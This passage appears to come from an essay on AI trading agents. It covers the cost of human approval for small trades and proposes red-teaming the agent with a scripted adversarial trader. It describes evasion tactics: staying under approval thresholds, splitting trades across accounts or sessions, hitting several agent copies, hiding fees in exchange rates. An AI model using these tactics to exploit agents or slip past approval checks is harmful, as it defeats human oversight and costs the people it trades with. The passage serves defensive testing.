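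Human approval is too expensive for small trades. If a person's time costs $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents, more than the 30 cents it might save. The developer could ask for approval only when an agent's total fees reach a few dollars, but a trader who knows the threshold can stay below it or spread the trades over several accounts. People who receive many routine requests may also start approving them without reading them.

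Before deployment, the developer should run the scripted trader against the complete system, including its controls. The script should rename items, split offers between sessions, approach several copies at once, hide fees in the exchange rate and make offers it won't honour. A failure usually points to a fault in ordinary software, which is much easier to fix than a preference cycle in a model.
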